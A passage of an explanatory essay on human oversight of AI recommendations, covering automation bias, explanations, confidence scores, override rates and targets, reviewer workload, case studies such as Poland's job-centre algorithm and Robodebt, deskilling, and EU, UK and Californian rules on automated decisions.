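The employees also knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, which may be partly why they trusted it. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of this knowledge and not being able to see how the model worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding how a system works would improve decisions elsewhere. But it does show that people can understand a formula and still overestimate their ability to correct it.

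### When an explanation is worth showing

People often ignore explanations, sometimes deliberately. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had participants act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), many chose not to see why an AI rated one applicant riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They were more likely to skip it if their bonus depended on repayment. The D^3 Institute at Harvard reports that participants placed more value on explanations only after someone showed them how an explanation could complement their own knowledge.

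Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on nurses' shifts. Participants liked the explanations but looked at them instead of the shift plan the decision depended on. The explanations made no significant difference to how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Three participants never noticed the explanations.

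An explanation seems most likely to help if checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by doing the reading task themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. A loan officer can more easily check an explanation that points to one line of a payslip than a paragraph about the applicant's general creditworthiness.

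Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They distinguish the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation, how far people fall short of that result without it, and how much it actually improves their decisions.

Suppose 40 of 100 recommendations about new businesses are wrong, and officers catch 12 of them. The bank then starts showing which income figure the system used, and a careful reader could recognize 25 of the errors because the figure is out of date. If officers were already catching 10 of those 25, this explanation could help them catch 15 more. If they now catch 16 errors in total, it has helped with four. They are still missing the other 11, so the bank should try making the income figure easier to notice before it adds more text. It should also check that officers aren't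 rejecting more correct recommendations.

Surveying staff on whether they like the explanations would not measure whether the explanations help them judge recommendations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model somewhat increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change people's accuracy, regardless of how persuasive the explanations were.

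But some research on these displays may judge people too harshly. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) examined 46 studies in which people made decisions with predictions displayed. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, even in principle. If participants couldn't have identified the best decision, their failure to choose it doesn't show that they misused the AI.

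### Making people think before they accept

If people judge a case before they see the recommendation, they have their own answer to compare with it. TIME (2026) describes research in which people who had enough time did worse if they used AI early, partly because they remembered less and adopted the model's framing. Those who used it after thinking the problem through engaged more deeply with opposing views.

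The main drawback of judging first is that it takes time, because people have to do work the system was meant to save them. They may also become attached to their first answer. In the credit-rating studies, participants gave their own estimates first and then moved too little towards an AI that was usually more accurate. Judging first is therefore better suited to assessing the bank's new businesses than its salaried applicants. It also doesn't fully protect people from the AI's influence. Chen and colleagues' participants judged every candidate first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them.

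Judging first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They start from the theory that people make most decisions with mental shortcuts, and so treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent instead of examining it. Their designs made people decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people rated the most effective ones lowest.

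That dislike could be a serious problem at work, where staff who find a delay annoying can look for a way round it every day. A loan officer who must enter a judgement before seeing the recommendation can type "approve" every time and correct it afterwards. The bank would notice this if it compared her first judgements with the files, but by then the extra step would have become useless.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of interruption matters. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, having to justify each decision helped students reject flawed suggestions. Chen and colleagues blocked the decision buttons for five seconds at each stage, mainly to prevent rushed answers, and people who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with the AI more than people who didn't. Every participant had the same delay, so the experiment can't show whether the delay helped, but a short wait evidently doesn't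 cancel the effect of a persuasive text.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the recommendations are right, so that about 80% of those marked "80%" are right. People can then spend more time on cases with low scores.

To be useful, a score has to be calibrated and also vary with how reliable each recommendation is. The bank's system is right in 92% of all cases, so it could show "92%" beside every recommendation and be calibrated, but officers couldn't tell which ones to doubt. Scores of 98% for salaried applicants, 87% for the established self-employed and 60% for new businesses would also be calibrated and much more helpful.

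Even informative confidence scores can lead people to check too little. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of breast cancer screening in which high scores increased clinicians' trust but also made them rely too much on the AI, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. Doubtful cases deserve extra time, but a badly calibrated score would direct that time to the wrong patients.

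### A fall in overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%

Yu and colleagues developed a scoring framework meant to increase clinicians' trust in AI diagnoses. They report that it reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% in 6,689 cases of heart and circulatory disease, and they describe this as a substantial improvement in agreement between AI and clinicians.

No clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. The researchers took old hospital records and had a language model generate a diagnosis for each case. The model also rated its own confidence and how clearly it could explain its answer, which the researchers call transparency. They then calculated a score:

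score = (weight × confidence) + (weight × similarity to the recorded diagnosis) + (weight × length score)

If the score fell below a threshold, they counted the diagnosis as overridden. The weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of its own transparency. Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence score of 0.8, a similarity of 0.2 and the full length score of 1:

| Transparency, as rated by the model | Calculation | Threshold | Result |
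|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| High | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.66 | 0.55 | Accepted |

The diagnosis is the same in both rows. It becomes acceptable because the model gave itself a better rating for clarity.

Because confidence was part of the score, the formula was almost certain to produce few overrides for confident diagnoses. The reported override rates of 99.3% for the least confident diagnoses and 1.7% for the most confident are therefore not evidence of how clinicians react to confidence. The overall rate fell because the researchers adjusted the model and the formula. They could have reduced it to zero by setting the threshold to zero.

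The formula also requires the diagnosis that doctors eventually recorded, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. Yu and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and plan to compare the framework with the decisions of practising physicians.

That comparison would have to show more than a lower override rate. The fall means that clinicians accepted about 3,600 more diagnoses, which is good only if enough of them were right. The researchers would need to count the wrong diagnoses that clinicians accepted and the right ones they overrode, with and without the framework. Independent experts would have to decide which diagnoses were right, and the test would have to use new patients, since the researchers tuned the thresholds on old records. The researchers would also need to check whether patients received better treatment.

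### Pointing to a case without recommending a decision

A system can also alert people to an important case and leave the decision entirely to them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested these "attention signals" with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

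Players did best at the critical moments when they saw the recommended move. But in the moves that followed, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only the warning improved less at the critical moments, but they thought more carefully and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, while weaker players got less. An experienced loan officer may therefore need only a note that an applicant's income has changed, but a new officer may not know how to act on it. Warnings also take time to act on, so they are a poor choice when someone has to respond within seconds.

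The chess recommendations were extremely accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether warnings help people avoid an AI's mistakes. Warnings should remove the temptation to copy a wrong answer, but staff could stop looking closely at cases without a warning, which would be a different kind of blind trust. The organization would have to check a sample of those cases too.

It would also lose its override log, because staff would have no recommendations to override. It could still compare staff decisions with the system's by having the software record its recommendations without showing them to staff.

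Another option is to show recommendations only where people are likely to be unsure or wrong. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin in which participants made 25 decisions. Those who received recommendations in this way made more accurate decisions than those who had an algorithm designed purely to predict well and those who had no algorithm.

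To copy this design, an organization needs to know where its own staff make mistakes without help. It can learn this from their initial judgements or from cases in which it withheld the recommendation. It would have to repeat the measurement from time to time, because staff who learn from feedback will start to need help with different cases.

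## Time, authority and protection for the people who decide

A clerk can use a confidence score or an explanation only if she has time to look at it. Suppose an office gives each clerk 120 cases in a six-hour shift. That leaves three minutes per case, regardless of the office's policy on careful review. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly and one minute to accept a recommendation without reading the file, she can read at most 26 files and must accept the recommendations on the other 94 without reading them.

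The office would need more than three clerks for each one it has now to read every file. If it can't hire them, it can at least use past reviews to choose which 26 of the 120 files the clerk reads, starting with the kinds of case where the system often fails. If the office instead tells her to check everything, she has to make that choice herself, and the office can claim that a person reviewed all 120.

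Overriding an AI recommendation takes time. If an employee needs an extra 12 minutes to phone the applicant and write down her reasons, each override uses up the time for four other cases. She falls behind whenever she overrides a recommendation, even though she is allowed to do so.

An override log from this office would mostly show how much time people had. Logs are just as misleading, and a review measures little besides compliance, when staff lack real authority to override, expect to be punished for doing so, or no longer know how to do the work themselves.

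### A company that doubled its output

AI can create this shortage of time by speeding up the work that people must review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

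Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. But for every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310, so the number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

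Automated reviewers covered much of the gap, reviewing 84% of pull requests, up from 19%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the missing human reviews had rarely caught anything, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. An approval without a comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

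The company had unusually good conditions for using AI, including no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other firms may see smaller increases. But developers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review found it no easier to keep up, although those with the heaviest loads may have been the most likely to try it.

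He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. That seems better than leaving changes unreviewed because tired reviewers ran out of time.

### Authority on paper

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change a jobseeker's category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that the advisers had too much work and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

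The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, cites Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's research on the same system. According to the advisers' handbook, the software recorded every change. One adviser remembered a trainer warning them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm, and anyone looking only at the log could have concluded that they agreed with it.

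*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, finds that policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology all affected how well advisers could oversee the system. Teaching advisers about automation bias would not have removed most of these obstacles.

Performance targets can also discourage staff from overriding a system, even when they have the authority and knowledge to do so. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices when the two didn't match. The EDPS reports that employees were supposed to validate the notices but passed many without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

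A large German bank let an AI decide every loan and required its loan officers to justify the decisions to customers, with no authority to override them. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a study that followed these officers from 2019 to 2025. The AI might give "unstable financial situation" as the reason for rejecting someone with a steady income and no open loans. Many officers didn't want to admit that they couldn't make sense of such reasons, so they hid the AI's role and gave familiar ones, such as a weak credit history, even when these had nothing to do with the decision. Customers noticed that the explanations didn't fit, and some moved to another bank.

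The bank also lost information. An officer who sees a steady earner rejected as "unstable" may have found a fault in the system, but she can't report it without admitting what she has been hiding from customers. If officers could record objections without changing the decision, the bank would at least have something to investigate.

Even people with full authority tend to use it for their employer's purposes. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from an AI that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

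### Overrides that suit the person overriding

Managers sometimes override an algorithm's rating to avoid an awkward conversation. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating worried about damaging their relationship with the employee, not about a technical flaw.

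Letting managers adjust the final rating made no difference. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood how the algorithm worked. But the experiment measured only whether managers used the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the ratings were right. A manager who controls the weights might also use them to produce a kinder rating, and that leniency would no longer show up as an override.

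An employer can look for leniency by comparing how often each manager overrides high and low ratings. Suppose a manager receives 40 ratings of each kind and overrides 4 of the high ones (10%) and 20 of the low ones (50%). Her overall rate of 30% hides that difference. The gap shows which cases somebody should examine, but it doesn't prove leniency, because the algorithm may be less accurate about weak performers.

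### Targets for the override rate

A manager who suspects blind trust may want staff to override more, while one who has paid for an expensive system may want them to override less. A target can do damage in either direction. Take organization B, whose staff made 500 overrides in 10,000 cases, 450 of them right:

| Rule | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 500 | 450 | 50 | 400 |
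| At most 3% | 300 | 270 | 30 | 560 |
| At least 8% | 800 | 461 | 339 | 678 |

The second row is calculated as if staff gave up 200 overrides at random, and the third as if they overrode 300 more recommendations, picked at random from those they would have accepted. Real staff would probably choose somewhat better. But staff who must find 300 more overrides have already made the ones they believed in, and nearly all the remaining recommendations are right.

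Employees who are given a target for how often they override the system can meet it without changing any decision that matters. To raise her override rate, a loan officer can cut a recommended loan from €12,000 to €11,900. To lower it, she can alter an input until the system recommends what she already wanted, which is worse than an honest override because it puts a false figure in the file.

The override rate is still worth watching because it can raise useful questions. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a high rate may come from a poor system, poor training or a confusing screen. If a manager needs a target, the catch rate is a better one, as long as she also counts the correct recommendations that staff wrongly override.

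### When a log becomes evidence against staff

Blame affects overrides even when nobody sets a target. Many offices treat a wrong override as the employee's mistake and a wrong acceptance as the system's. Suppose an officer expects four times as much blame for the first as for the second. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, she risks less blame by overriding only when:

4 × (1 − p) < p

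She will therefore accept the recommendation unless she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one do equal harm, her employer would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure. If she is 70% sure in each of 100 cases, and 70 of the recommendations are in fact wrong, accepting them all to protect herself produces 70 errors, 40 more than overriding them all would.

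The remedy is to judge accepting a recommendation and disagreeing with it by the same standard, so that following the system isn't automatically safe. Either decision is reasonable if the person read what she needed to, relied on facts that were in the file or that she could point to, and followed the procedure, regardless of the outcome.

A decision record holds much of what a manager would need for a disciplinary case, including how long the employee took, what she wrote and how things turned out. An organization may start collecting this to learn about its system and then, after an expensive mistake, search it for someone to blame. After that, staff are likely to accept more recommendations and to write reasons that protect themselves rather than explain their decisions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can have this chilling effect and suggests that how an organization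 conducts and communicates the monitoring can help limit it.

If the log leaves out names, which would be the simplest way to protect staff, nobody can find the manager who rejects only harsh ratings or an officer who keeps refusing applicants from one neighbourhood. People harmed by such decisions have a strong claim to have someone answer for them. The Dutch authority tries to both protect staff and keep them accountable. It says that staff should not be punished for a mistake, but that they are not free from all consequences and that the organization must be able to assess the quality of their work.

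A workable arrangement separates the two uses but allows a few exceptions. The review team replaces names with codes, and managers see only team results. The organization lists in advance the few grounds for revealing a name, such as suspected fraud, discrimination or deliberately ignoring the procedure. Someone outside the employee's line of management decides whether a case qualifies. If an employee's overrides are honest but often wrong, she gets feedback and training first. If that fails, the employer may have to move her to other work, and it should tell employees about this possibility at the start.

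The organization shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court or regulator may demand the records. No study described here compares a separated log with an ordinary one. The Polish case suggests that people override recommendations less often when they fear the log, but it doesn't show that separating the log would have reassured them.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

An employee with plenty of time and nothing to fear may still be unable to recognize a bad recommendation if she has stopped making such decisions herself. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organizations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

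Some of the most direct evidence that skill fades comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so part of the fall may reflect different patients or busier doctors.

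Software developers may face a similar problem. He and colleagues cite work suggesting that relying on AI for a long time can weaken the ability to evaluate and debug its output, the skill a reviewer needs most.

The obvious precaution is to have people decide some cases without the system. An organization that withholds recommendations as a test already does this, and those cases also give staff practice if they later learn whether they were right. New employees probably need more of this practice because they have no earlier skill to rely on.

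Practice at deciding without the AI also has to fit into the shift. If the clerk with 120 cases decides one in 20 unaided, at ten minutes each, those six cases take an hour. She then has about two minutes and 40 seconds for each of the other 114. Unless the office lowers her quota, the time she spends practising her judgement will leave her less chance to use it on the remaining cases.

### Who reviews, how often, and who settles disagreements

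The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns many of these concerns into about 40 items. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not designed for formal compliance assessments. Companies can use it too, but ticking every item wouldn't prove that they had met any legal duty.

The EDPS wants institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. It recommends regularly introducing anomalies to see whether operators notice, provided this harms neither the operators' performance nor the people affected. After a failure, the institution should look for the root cause instead of a scapegoat. Operators should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks while they review, and breaks after demanding decisions. The EDPS also recommends periodically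 testing operators without the system.

These measures are sensible, but an institution could satisfy some of them without achieving much. The EDPS doesn't say how high the maximum workload may be, so an office could set it at 120 cases and still satisfy that item. The checklist includes explicit protection from reprisals for operators who halt the entire system, but not for those who override a single decision, which they will have to do far more often. It also lists override frequency as a possible performance indicator, which carries the risks already described. The EDPS also asks institutions to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which is more important than how often operators override the system.

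The EDPS calls for internal audits and an independent outside audit but doesn't say who should sit on the review team. The team should probably include someone experienced in the work, someone who understands the system, and at least one person who doesn't answer to the manager whose staff made the decisions. Neither the system's developer nor that manager should run the review alone, because the developer has a motive to conclude that the overrides were wrong and the manager has a motive to find no problems.

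How often the team should meet depends on what it is looking for. A broken input can do harm every day, so somebody should read the reasons for overrides at least weekly, and daily where a mistake could injure someone. Judging how good the overrides are takes more cases, so it makes sense to wait at least a quarter before drawing conclusions. With 500 overrides a year, the team gets about 42 a month. If 60% of those are right, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 9 points for a quarter's 125. The team should also hold an extra review after each system update, which is when the EDPS asks institutions to re-evaluate their oversight procedures.

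For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS recommends that at least two people review the case independently, with a documented way to break ties and, if necessary, an appeal to senior management. The same procedure should apply when a person disagrees with a system's high-confidence recommendation, since high confidence shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

A senior manager should not always have the last word. When two clerks disagree about whether a contract is genuine, someone who knows contracts should decide, but management should settle disagreements about how much risk the bank should take on new businesses. If a deadline arrives before a dispute is settled, the safest choice is usually the one that is easier to undo, such as continuing a benefit for two more weeks.

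Some old cases will still have no clear answer after a third reviewer has looked back at them. The team should record those as unresolved instead of forcing a verdict. If half the unresolved cases concern seasonal income, for example, the organization probably needs a clearer rule on it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets two main duties on human oversight, according to DLA Piper's summary. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and interrupt it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

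Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law covers, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

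In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. Under European guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture isn't enough. The Dutch data protection authority adds that a person's involvement is less meaningful when they have less time, but it sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organizations must train and instruct staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

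The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and they require organizations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. They permit such decisions more widely than EU law does, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to contest it and have a person intervene.

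California finalized privacy regulations on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as loans and hiring. The rules do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

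None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case or a number of decisions to sample. None requires organizations to find out how many wrong recommendations their staff accept or whether overrides improve decisions, and none specifically protects an employee who overrides a recommendation in good faith and turns out to be wrong. An organization could argue that "support" in Article 26 means only a manual and a help desk. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) similarly finds that neither EU law adequately addresses the quality of oversight or how the people who carry it out fit into an organization's governance.

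The data protection rules also give organizations a reason to exaggerate how much their staff contribute to decisions, because the restrictions on automated decisions don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved. The Dutch authority suggests counting how often staff reject the algorithm's output as a starting point for further investigation. A company that expects regulators to check only that number may be tempted to ask staff to reject more recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are wrong.
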